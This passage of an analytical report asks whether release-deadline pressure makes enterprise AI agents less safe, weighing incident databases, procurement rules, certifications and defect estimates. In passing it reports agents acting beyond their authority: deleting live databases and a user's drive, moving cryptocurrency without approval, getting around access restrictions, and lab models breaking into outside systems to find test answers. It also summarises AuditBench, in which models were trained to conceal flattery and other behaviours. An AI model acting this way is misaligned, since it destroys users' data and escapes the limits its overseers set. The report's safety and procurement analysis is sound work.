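| GitHub Copilot | Vendor | Unknown | Neither |

No case falls under "deadline and omitted check", but that is only weak evidence against haste as a cause. Incident accounts mostly describe the minutes before a failure and the repairs afterwards. Deadlines appear in contracts, release plans and staff emails, which companies rarely publish. Those records could change how several of these cases are grouped.

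Replit and Railway added safeguards soon after their incidents, which suggests that they were not technically difficult. Each company could probably have added them earlier. A shortage of time could explain why neither did, but so could giving new features a higher priority or not expecting an agent to delete a live database.

Buyers, users or hosts made the most important decision in four of the six cases. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they cannot show that two-thirds of all incidents arise that way. They do suggest that vendor testing would prevent only some incidents.

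### What the incident databases can add

The largest collection aimed at this kind of failure comes from Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security vendor Cyera. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, used a language model to sort them, and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system did direct harm without an outside attacker.

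Cyera published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) in a series of posts accompanying the launch of its product for protecting companies from their agents, so it has a commercial reason to find many such cases. Still, the collection gives more detail than the surveys do, and anyone can look up some of the events.

Halamish and Tokarev sort incidents by their effects:

- 59 involved poor access controls, or an agent getting around a restriction.
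- 22 exposed data or secrets.
- 137 did other damage. Of these, 65 involved deletion or destroyed code, 30 disrupted a service or physical operation, 23 silently corrupted information, and 19 lost money.

The three categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and the article does not explain the difference. A few cases may also appear more than once. Halamish and Tokarev describe three separate incidents in which an agent caught in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000. These could be three different agents, but it seems at least as likely that they are one story retold with different details.

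Some cases have little to do with enterprise agents. One person complained on GitHub that Claude Code had moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between his own accounts without approval. Another left the same agent unattended for about 40 minutes and reported that it had deleted much of his computer's main drive. Neither case involves a buyer with a procurement process, and both reports are individual users' complaints rather than post-mortems.

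An omitted check would account for 124 of the 218 cases, or 57%, if all 65 deletions happened without a confirmation step and all 59 access cases lacked a proper restriction. Halamish and Tokarev write that coding agents without a confirmation step caused the overwhelming majority of the deletions. The true share could be lower, because some agents got around existing controls, or higher, because the exposed data and runaway bills often point to a missing control as well.

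This collection's categories do not record deadlines, so nobody can use it to calculate the share of incidents with a documented deadline. Researchers could draw 50 cases at random, ask the companies about their schedules, and have two people classify each case independently. If five of the 50 had both a deadline and an omitted check, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. If companies disclosed only one in three of the deadlines that mattered, the true share would be closer to 30%.

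Even if a high share of incidents involved rushed agents, that would not prove that haste causes incidents. If 80% of incidents involved agents with a tight deadline, but 80% of all agents had one, the deadline would make no apparent difference. Figures about omitted checks also need to be compared with how often those checks are omitted overall. Mills reports from IBM's study that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, while in EMA's survey about 67% of all respondents did not limit their agents to the access each task needed. The two surveys define good access control differently, so the 25-point gap is only weak evidence that better controls prevent breaches.

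Public databases also miss incidents. Halamish and Tokarev think they have seen only a fraction, since a company that leaks a password and replaces it in time has little reason to tell anyone. Their 344 verified cases are far fewer than expected if 88% of large firms had a confirmed incident in a single year. Secrecy explains some of the difference, and the surveys' loose definitions probably explain some too. WitnessAI's *Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026) cites only a few documented cases, even though WitnessAI also sells security products.

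Incident databases can also include entries that don't describe a specific incident. The OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) is an entry in its incident monitor, but the source is a report on security breaches across many companies, and by its own description the entry involves no specific AI incident. The OECD's *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026) similarly rests on an opinion poll by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals. Halamish and Tokarev drew some of their raw records from OECD trackers, so there is good reason to ignore their headline figure of over 7,200 and use only the verified cases.

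The growth in incident counts is equally hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 public cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they connect to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. Wider use alone could account for the rise, and journalists and users may also have become quicker to report incidents.

### Failures during laboratory tests

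Model developers have also had serious incidents while testing their own models. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several from July and August 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. Anthropic disclosed three cases of Claude models entering other organisations' live systems, one of which went unnoticed for months. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company during a security test, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used an unintended internet connection to look up answers.

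Some of these laboratory failures harmed real organisations. But no customer had deployed the agents, and the developers were often testing the agents' ability to attack computer systems. An agent that handles refunds for a company, for example, has different tools, instructions and permissions. The failures are evidence of what the models can do and how well developers contain them, but they cannot be used to estimate how often customers' agents fail.

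They also do not show that longer testing would have prevented the harm, because the harm occurred during testing. A developer in a hurry might carelessly leave a test environment connected to the internet. Haste would then be the cause, but the remedy would be better containment, and running the same tests for longer would create more chances for an escape.

News reports sometimes mix failures in laboratory tests with failures in customers' agents. Mills first describes the April database deletion as one of 19 unsanctioned actions recorded by the UK's AI Security Institute, then attributes the record to the AI Incident Database, a public archive. The 19 actions came from models at five major laboratories, while the deleted database belonged to a company selling car rental software. Mills also reports that the archive added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, most commonly agents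 acting on outside systems without permission. If many of those entries came from laboratory tests, the total could rise because developers ran more tests, even if customers' agents became safer.

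## What buyers require of vendors and whether it makes agents safer

Buyers can make careful testing profitable by refusing to sign without evidence of it, but few seem to do so. Common certifications mostly cover data security and management processes, and the most detailed testing terms are in US government purchasing. Experiments in other fields show that outside checks can improve behaviour, especially when the firm being checked does not choose and pay the examiner. The fourth premise, that procurement requirements do not cancel the effect of time-to-market pressure, is therefore probably true of most agent purchases today. A buyer that tests an agent thoroughly itself could be an exception.

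### Four ways to change a vendor's incentives

A buyer can ask for evidence before purchase, so that the sale depends on test results. The retailer might require the refund agent to complete a set of trial refunds without a single mistake. The number of trials determines how much this rewards a careful vendor:

| Trials | Chance of passing if the agent fails on 1 request in 1,000 | Chance of passing if it fails on 1 in 10,000 |
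|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |

With 200 trials, the worse agent passes nearly as often as the better one, so five more weeks of work would win the vendor few extra sales. With 3,000 trials, the better agent passes much more often than the worse one, though it still fails about a quarter of the time. The retailer has to keep its trial cases secret, because a vendor that knows them can adjust its agent to pass.

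Certification lets many buyers rely on one examination by an outside auditor, which costs less than 40 separate examinations and can reveal some aspects of quality that buyers cannot see for themselves. But a vendor only has to meet the requirements the auditor checks, and it can shop around for a lenient auditor, as vendors did under the Common Criteria.

Contract terms affect vendors after the sale. Audit rights let the buyer inspect the vendor's test records, so a vendor that skips tests risks being caught. A duty to report incidents makes failures harder to hide and gives other customers time to protect themselves. Liability makes the vendor pay for some of the harm, but software contracts often cap it, commonly at about a year's fees.

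A liability cap can remove most of a vendor's incentive to delay a release. In the earlier example, a vendor gained £140,000 by releasing its agent five weeks early, and a fault cost four retailers a total of £800,000. If the vendor were liable for the full loss, it would be better off waiting if it thought such a fault was more than 17.5% likely. If each contract capped liability at the £50,000 annual fee, the vendor would pay at most £200,000, and would be better off waiting only if it thought the fault was more than 70% likely.

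Insurance shifts losses to an insurer, which then has its own reasons to check the vendor. The insurer can charge careful vendors less or refuse cover until a vendor adds a safeguard. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many cyber insurers began to demand multi-factor authentication. However, an insured vendor pays for less of the loss itself, so it may have less reason to prevent one, and its policy may not cover agents. Since January 2026, standard wordings from Verisk, which drafts policy terms for many American insurers, have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A buyer that asks only whether a vendor has insurance could therefore have no protection when an agent causes a loss.

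### What American government buyers must ask for

American federal agencies have to follow unusually detailed rules on testing the AI they buy. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, set them out in a memorandum (Vought, 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). According to the National Law Review, they apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025. Agencies must:

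- test proposed products before choosing one, to the greatest extent practicable;
- secure the right to evaluate the product regularly, for example every quarter;
- use their own data in any independent evaluation, keep it from the vendor where possible, and make it as similar as possible to the data in real use;
- describe the vendor's testing procedures in the contract.

Vendors must give agencies the access and time they need for an independent evaluation. An agency buying the refund agent could try it on its own duplicate customer records and half-cancelled orders, which the vendor's engineers have never seen. An agency can let the vendor run the tests instead, but it then has to monitor the tests closely and ask for results detailed enough to reproduce, if practicable.

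The terms on updates are weaker. Vought only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, or that the vendor return to the old version if it doesn't. Vought also says agencies should consider asking for notice of new AI features. Because the models underlying agents change, these optional terms may matter as much for agents as the compulsory ones.

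The rules also exempt national security systems and common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. They would usually cover a product sold mainly as an agent, but might not cover an agent added to widely used office software.

Vought's memorandum binds agencies but not vendors. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the government would have to change its purchasing regulations to make AI-specific directives binding on contractors. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government, has since moved toward binding contractors by issuing a contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

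An alert by the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, lists agentic systems among the products the clause covers if they process government data. The clause requires vendors to report a material violation within 72 hours, and to report within seven calendar days any material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural limits, or worsens performance. The government can run automated assessments for safety and other factors, and can suspend use at any time. These terms override conflicting ones in the vendor's standard contract.

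The seven-day rule requires the vendor to notify the buyer, but not to get permission, so the weakened agent may already be running when the buyer hears about it. Vendors can also report only the changes they notice, and a vendor that rushes to adopt a new model without repeating its tests may not know that the agent has become easier to manipulate.

The clause caps the decommissioning costs a vendor must pay if the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failure. The cap is 25% of the affected order, so a vendor would pay at most $50,000 on a $200,000 order. This covers removing the product, but not necessarily the harm it did.

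GSA changed the clause after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that some commenters were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice. The clause is less than two months old, so nobody can yet measure whether it has changed how vendors test.

### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both vendors and buyers, but the most demanding ones are not yet in force and will not apply to most enterprise agents. They cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Vendors will have to manage risks, test the product and document how it works. Buyers will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

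An amending regulation has postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, gives the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, including hiring and credit;
- 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product laws, such as those on machinery.

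The refund agent would not normally count as high-risk. The same product would count as high-risk if the retailer used it to rank job applicants, and that change of purpose could give the retailer some of the vendor's legal duties. For most of the listed high-risk uses, though, the company responsible assesses its own compliance without an outside auditor.

The act could also add some time pressure. Systems already on the market when the duties begin generally remain exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor of hiring agents therefore has a reason to launch by November 2027, even if its engineers want three more months.

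### Official advice on agents

The most specific official guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is only advice. CISA (2026), the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, released it on 1 May with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises buyers to start with limited permissions and extend them gradually as they learn how the agent behaves. Under the guidance, a person should approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

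One of its invented scenarios closely resembles the refund agent. A company uses an agent to sort customer support requests and adds another supplier's scheduling tool without properly reviewing the tool's permissions. The system checks permissions once, at startup, and relies on that result afterwards. An attacker who takes over the scheduling tool can reach customer accounts and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A buyer could prevent this by requiring the vendor to check permissions at every request, which is easy to write into a contract and to test.

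The guidance expresses much less confidence in testing how agents behave. It warns that the results of existing evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real use, and that these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". No vendor can therefore fully prove that its agent is secure, however long it delays the launch. Buyers have good reason to require limits on the agent's actions and ways to reverse them, as well as test results.

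The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised individuals in August to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and have a person approve and monitor the agents' actions. Neither document is binding, but a retailer can make any of the recommendations binding by adding it to a contract.

### What the common certificates cover

SOC 2 is a report by an independent accounting firm on a service company's controls, and business software vendors often provide one to customers. A Type I report assesses whether the controls are suitably designed as of a particular date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three and 12 months. Every report covers security, but vendors can choose whether to include processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. The refund agent's vendor could therefore have an excellent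 SOC 2 report that contains no evidence about how often the agent pays the wrong amount.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI, and keep improving its processes. An auditor can certify that the organisation does these things. The standard does not set a maximum failure rate for a product, so one certified vendor's agent could fail on one request in 1,000 and another's on one in 10,000.

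Of the three, AIUC-1 comes closest to testing an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, published it in 2025. AIUC-1 covers security, safety and reliability, among other areas, and requires outside testing for problems such as invented answers and unauthorised tool calls. Certificates last a year, with new tests at least every three months. A company that sells insurance has a reason to want accurate tests, since unsafe agents can lead to costly claims, but it also earns more if many vendors qualify.

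| Requirement | Who has to follow it | Whether it covers the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Vought's memorandum | Most federal agencies | Yes, through tests on the agency's data |
| GSA clause | Vendors with the clause in their contracts | Partly, through assessments and notice of weaker safeguards |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Vendors and buyers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, but only for high-risk uses |
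| Allied agencies' guidance | Nobody | Yes |
| SOC 2 | Vendors whose buyers ask for it | Usually very little |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Vendors whose buyers ask for it | Indirectly, through the vendor's processes |
| AIUC-1 | Vendors whose buyers ask for it | Yes, through outside tests |

### What private buyers ask for

Opet (2025), JPMorgan's chief information security officer, wrote in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* that fierce competition had pushed software providers to put new features ahead of security, which often led to rushed releases. Several of the bank's suppliers had suffered incidents over the previous three years, and the bank had to cut off some of them. Opet added that the rapid growth of AI agents and similar services was spreading the risks further.

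He asked suppliers for continuous evidence that their controls work, instead of annual compliance checks, and urged other buyers to reject unsafe ways of connecting products to their systems. His letter is useful testimony from a buyer that sees many vendors, but it gives no figures on release schedules or on how many incidents came from rushed products. The letter also doesn't bind vendors, and the bank, one of the world's largest, probably appealed to them publicly because its contracts had not been enough to get what it wanted.

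Okta's *Survey* (2026) suggests that many buyers care about the security of agents but few treat it as a condition of purchase. The firm AlphaSights asked 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026 how controls on agents would affect their decisions to renew important software:

- 17% called the controls a significant requirement.
- 59% said they would have a strong positive influence.
- 22% said they would have a moderate positive influence.

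Okta adds these together and reports that 98% will take agent controls into account. For a vendor deciding whether to delay a release, the 17% matters more, because buyers who are only positively influenced by controls can still choose a product that is cheaper or available sooner. With 150 respondents, the true value of the 17% could plausibly be between about 12% and 24%.

Okta sells software that manages who and what can access a company's systems. It also promotes its own protocol for connecting agents to applications, which the survey asked about by name. The controls mostly concern what an agent can reach, not how thoroughly the vendor tested it. The survey also asked about renewals, which may come a year or more after the first sale, so a vendor that needs customers quickly has less reason to worry about what they will require at renewal.

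Still, 69% of respondents said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. If that is accurate, some vendors are already losing sales because buyers don't trust their products. Better evidence of security could then lead buyers to adopt sooner, which gives vendors a commercial reason to test even when no contract requires it.

### Whether requirements change what vendors do

Disciplined development seems to reduce defects, and buyers can ask for it. The US Defense Department funded the Capability Maturity Model, the five-level scale described earlier, to help it judge software contractors. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, studied 30 products that one IT company built over 12 years. A 1% improvement in process maturity was associated with about 1.6% higher quality, measured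 by defects relative to product size.

More mature processes took extra work, but they saved the company more work by reducing defects, so projects took less time overall. If this applies to agent vendors, requiring a disciplined process need not delay the launch once the vendor has adopted it. But the company's staff and tools probably improved over those 12 years too, and the study doesn't show what happens when a reluctant vendor adopts a process just to win a contract.

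Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that an organisation has five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. According to the government, organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

Careful firms are more likely to seek certificates, so certification may have caused much less than a 92% reduction in claims. Suppose 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless firms make a claim each year. If every careful firm gets a certificate and no careless firm does, certified firms will be 80% less likely to make a claim than uncertified firms, even if certification changes nothing about how they work.

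A certificate of this kind would still help the retailer choose a careful vendor. It could also help careful vendors win sales, which would gradually make the products on the market safer. This benefit disappears if careless vendors can get the same certificate.

Random assignment avoids the selection problem. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied California workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection. Injury rates fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that had not been picked, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales. An outside check can therefore make a firm safer even if the firm did not ask for it, though these inspectors worked for the state and could impose fines.

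Auditors behave differently when they depend on the firms they examine. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some industrial plants had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly split 473 plants into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

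Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer buy a favourable report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. However, factory audits provide similar evidence. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

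Agent vendors generally choose and pay the auditors who examine them for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. Professional rules and the risk of losing accreditation should make these auditors more honest than those in Gujarat, but they still depend on vendors for repeat business. An agency that tests an agent itself under Vought's rules avoids this conflict because its staff don't lose a customer by reporting a failure, though they may be in a hurry for other reasons.

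### How requirements fail

Buyers' questionnaires often contain questions that nearly every vendor can answer well. If a buyer asks whether the vendor tests its agent against prompt injection, a vendor that has tried 20 attacks and one that has tried 20,000 can both say yes. Vendors also reuse standard answers for each new customer, so an answer may describe an older version of the product. Asking for the number of attacks tried, the share that succeeded and the date of the last test would make it harder for vendors to give uninformative answers.

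Some answers to security questions are wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel its policy with the electronics manufacturer International Control Services, which had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack, Travelers concluded that the manufacturer had used it only to protect its firewall. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy, but Travelers had discovered the problem too late for the requirement to prevent the harm.

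Certificates can also become outdated when the vendor changes the underlying model. Suppose the refund agent's SOC 2 report covers January to June, the vendor switches to a new model in August, and the retailer signs in October. The report may be accurate, but it contains no evidence about the version the retailer is buying.

More frequent testing can still leave customers using an untested model most of the time. If a vendor changes models every six weeks and an outside tester examines the agent every 13, the tested model stays in use for about three weeks after the test on average, and customers use untested models for the other ten. With an annual test, the untested period is about 49 weeks out of 52. Buyers could close most of this gap by requiring the vendor to repeat a fixed set of tests before every model change, which Vought encourages but does not require.

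Urgent federal projects can get exemptions from AI safety requirements. Agencies must follow minimum safety practices for high-impact AI, which includes systems whose output is the main basis for decisions about people's rights or access to services. An official can waive a practice if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must track and report these waivers and disclose them publicly, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

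Private buyers usually have no such duty. A director of the retailer could approve an exception in one email, and nobody outside the company would know. Urgent projects are the most likely to get exceptions, and their vendors are also the most likely to have cut their own testing. However, the EMA survey found that reviews do delay some projects.

### Audits sold on speed

Vendors in a hurry will pay for quick certificates when buyers demand them. The start-up Delve promised to help companies obtain certifications such as SOC 2 in days instead of months. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of achieving that speed by fraud. The writer alleged that the company faked evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that simply approved them, and told customers they complied fully when it had skipped major requirements (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

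Delve disputed the accusations and said its customers' reports were similar because they used standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Customers including Lovable, which sells an AI app-building tool, and 11x, which sells AI sales agents, announced that they were switching providers. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* said that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, had reportedly asked the company to leave.

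None of this proves that Delve fabricated evidence, since customers may leave a supplier to protect their own reputations whether or not the accusations are true. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treated the central claims as unproven. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, wrote that he had not verified them but thought they were specific enough to take seriously. Delve's customers did not necessarily have poor security either, since a company can have good controls even if the report on them is worthless.

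The case illustrates a weakness whether or not the accusations are true. Software can gather evidence for an audit in days, but it cannot shorten the months over which controls must be tested for a Type II report. A buyer can therefore ask which type of report a vendor has, what period it covers and who the auditor was. Buyers have a reason to ask, because IANS warned that companies relying on flawed certificates could face the liability themselves.

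If the allegations were true, the effect of hurry would be worse than a missing certificate, because the retailer would believe that someone had checked the vendor and might test less itself.

### The cost of delay and the burden on small vendors

Stricter requirements are not always worth their cost. If the refund agent would save the retailer £4,000 a week, a thorough review that delays it by six weeks costs £24,000. If the review would prevent a £200,000 loss from a serious fault, it is worth the delay when the chance of such a fault is above 12%. The same review would be a waste for an agent that only drafts replies and is unlikely to cause more than £5,000 of damage. A bank like Bradesco, which sorts uses of AI by risk, can reserve long reviews for riskier agents.

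Testing requirements cost small vendors more per customer. An independent test that costs £30,000 adds £750 per contract for a vendor with 40 customers, but £15,000 for a vendor with two, or 30% of each £50,000 contract. If strict requirements drive small vendors out, buyers will have fewer products to choose from, and the remaining vendors may be the ones best at paperwork. A large vendor may also refuse a small retailer's terms, so the buyers least able to test an agent themselves often have little power to make the vendor test it.

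Shared standards reduce this burden. If 40 customers each send a questionnaire that takes three working days to answer, the vendor spends 120 working days, more than half a year of one employee's time. One certificate that all 40 accept would free that employee to write realistic test cases, but all 40 buyers would then depend on the same auditor. To reduce duplicated work, GSA narrowed its clause, which now applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data.

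A requirement can even increase schedule pressure if the buyer does not change the launch date. The refund agent's engineers have nine weeks before 1 October. If the retailer adds a six-week review and keeps that date, the engineers have to deliver after three weeks, and schedule pressure rises from 0.36 to 0.79. The review may then find many faults that nobody has time to repair. Moving the launch to 12 November would give the engineers nine weeks and the reviewers six. Refunds would still be automated before Christmas, provided the review finds nothing that takes long to fix.

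## An estimate of the effect, worked through with numbers

A short calculation can indicate how much schedule pressure might reduce an enterprise agent's safety and what the effect's size depends on. The base case uses illustrative round numbers, and published figures help only in judging how far the true values could be from those round numbers.

The calculation has two steps:

escaped defects = defects before final testing × (1 − share caught)

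expected harm = escaped defects × chance that each is triggered × loss when triggered

Final testing here means all the testing after the agent is built and before it is released. A request triggers a defect when it makes the agent fail. For example, a customer who paid by gift card asks for a refund, and the agent issues the refund twice.

### The base case

Suppose the refund agent has 100 defects when final testing begins. With enough time, testing catches 80% of them and misses 20. Under pressure, the engineers introduce ten more defects and testing catches only 70% of the 110, so it misses 33, a rise of 65%. Most of the rise comes from weaker testing. The extra defects alone would have raised the number missed to 22, and the lower catch rate alone would have raised it to 30.

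The retailer might then demand test evidence before signing, which would raise the catch rate to 78%. An average of 24.2 defects would still escape, 21% more than without pressure. Cancelling the effect would require a catch rate of about 82%, higher than the unhurried team's, because the hurried engineers made more mistakes. The 78% is a guess, since the research on certification does not measure how many defects a certificate helps to catch.

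If each escaped defect has a 10% chance of causing a failure in the first year, at a cost of £5,000, the three versions compare as follows:

| | Enough time | Under pressure | Under pressure, with procurement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects before final testing | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Share caught | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| Escaped defects | 20 | 33 | 24.2 |
| Expected harm in the first year | £10,000 | £16,500 | £12,100 |

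Researchers who simulate software projects make similar assumptions. Kuutila and colleagues list six simulations that model how shorter schedules affect quality, and all six assume that quality falls. In one, excessive pressure increases mistakes and weakens reviews. These simulations rest largely on interviews and earlier literature, so they support the direction of the two changes but not their size.

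### Why it matters how good testing was

The same cut in testing has very different effects depending on how much testing caught before. These examples all start with 100 defects:

| Share caught before the cut | Share caught after | Escaped defects | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5 → 10 | 100% |
| 80% | 70% | 20 → 30 | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 50 → 60 | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 80 → 90 | 12.5% |

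The last cut lets ten more defects through and the first only five, but the buyer in the last row already faced 80. If the vendor in the last row stopped testing altogether, escaped defects would rise by a quarter, from 80 to 100. For the vendor in the first row, they would rise from five to 100.

So if tests for agents catch few defects, skipping them adds little expected harm, and permissions, approval steps and ways to reverse actions matter more. Suppose testing catches 20% of defects, and the retailer caps refunds and keeps backups that let it reverse most mistakes. If the average loss falls from £5,000 to £1,000, expected harm falls by 80%. To get the same reduction through testing alone, the vendor would have to raise its catch rate from 20% to 84%.

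Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran fixed checks on an agent's changes before the changes reached live systems. One team let its agent reach those systems only through a software layer that hid their details. These protections can have faults, so a vendor still has to test them, but a refund cap is much easier to test than a language model.

### Published catch rates for ordinary software

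The most widely quoted figures come from the software consultant Capers Jones. His *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2011) put the average share of defects that American projects removed before delivery at about 85%, with a range from below 80% to about 99%. He counts total defects as those found during development plus those customers report in the first 90 days after delivery. If developers find 90 and customers report ten, the share removed is 90%.

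Jones's average includes inspections of designs and code, so it probably overstates what final testing achieves alone. Single kinds of test catch much less. On average, tests of the whole system catch 42% of defects and acceptance tests catch 35%. Several weak stages can still catch most defects together. In one of his examples, four stages catch 38%, 40%, 35% and 42% of the defects remaining at each stage, which leaves about 14% of the original total. Jones also allows for repairs that introduce new defects, but he mostly subtracts these from the remaining defects when he should add them. Correcting this lowers the share of defects caught in the example from 85% to about 83%.

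Without the last of those four stages, about 24% of defects would escape, a rise of 72%. The base case's fall from 80% to 70% has the same effect as skipping one stage that catches a third of the remaining defects. This is a moderate assumption for a vendor that loses five of its 14 weeks.

There are good reasons to distrust Jones's averages. DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* found the same numbers in his presentations from 2000 to 2013, although several were billed as surveys of the current state of the art. Jones acknowledged that such data is biased, because very few companies track defects precisely enough. Short counting periods can also make testing look more effective than it was. One company counted escaped defects for six months, but its customers typically took a year to begin pilots and up to two years to install the product fully. Most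 of their reports came after that.

Records from telecommunications software give a firmer basis. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) lists fault densities for ten releases and projects at one multinational company. These densities imply that between 62% and 97% of known faults were found before release, with six of the ten above 90%. Across five consecutive releases of one product, the share ranged from 62% to 92%, so between 8% and 38% of known faults escaped. The true catch rates for those five were lower, because the data omits faults found in operation. The study did not record schedule pressure, so the variation may have had nothing to do with it.

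All these rates count only defects that someone eventually finds. *Research Report*, a paper on errors that appear after release, states that testing typically uncovers only a small fraction of errors. Each remaining error is unlikely to cause a failure, but together they often cause a significant number of failures.

### Catch rates for AI systems

There is no comparable figure for enterprise agents. The nearest comes from an experiment on language models with planted faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) trained 56 versions of a model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or inventing citations, and not to admit it. Another AI system then questioned each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong. It guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. With additional tools, the success rate ranged from 22.3% to 58.0%,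 and the best tool reached 86.6% on the versions that were easiest to investigate.

A vendor's own tests could do better or worse. The researchers had hidden the faults, which made them harder to find, but the investigating system was told that each version had one and could guess ten times. The models also had no customer records or payments to mishandle. The differences between behaviours may be a better guide than the average. Through ordinary conversation, the system identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Repeating a test that is poorly suited to a fault may therefore do little to help find it.

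Longer testing of agents can also bring slow returns. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures in 5,001 real coding-agent sessions into 538 types. At first, the chance that the next session would contain a new type of failure was about 15%. Establishing with 95% confidence that this chance had fallen below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average. If the refund agent behaved similarly, losing the last few hundred trials would make little difference, but skipping a whole kind of test might matter a lot. The method also treats every new failure alike, so it cannot rule out one that is very rare and very expensive.

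### Low, middle and high cases

These figures suggest a wide range for the effect of pressure. The low case starts near the AuditBench result for ordinary conversation and assumes no extra mistakes. The middle case is the base case. The high case starts with excellent testing and assumes 47% more defects, the difference Cataldo found between the least and most pressured projects.

| Case | Defects before final testing | Share caught | Escaped defects | Rise |
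|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 → 100 | 35% → 30% | 65 → 70 | 8% |
| Middle | 100 → 110 | 80% → 70% | 20 → 33 | 65% |
| High | 100 → 147 | 95% → 85% | 5 → 22 | 341% |

The hurried vendor in the high case still releases a product with far fewer defects than the unhurried vendor in the low case, so a retailer choosing between those two should prefer the hurried vendor.

Changing one input of the middle case at a time identifies the most important:

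| Input | Values tried | Rise in escaped defects |
|---|---|---|
| Share caught without pressure, falling by ten points | 35% to 95% | 27% to 230% |
| Fall in the share caught | 5 to 20 points | 38% to 120% |
| Extra mistakes | 0% to 47% | 50% to 120% |

The result depends most on the share that testing caught before the pressure. This is also the input with the least evidence for agents, so quoting the 65% as an estimate for agents in general assumes that tests of agents work about as well as tests of ordinary software.

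### When some defects matter more than others

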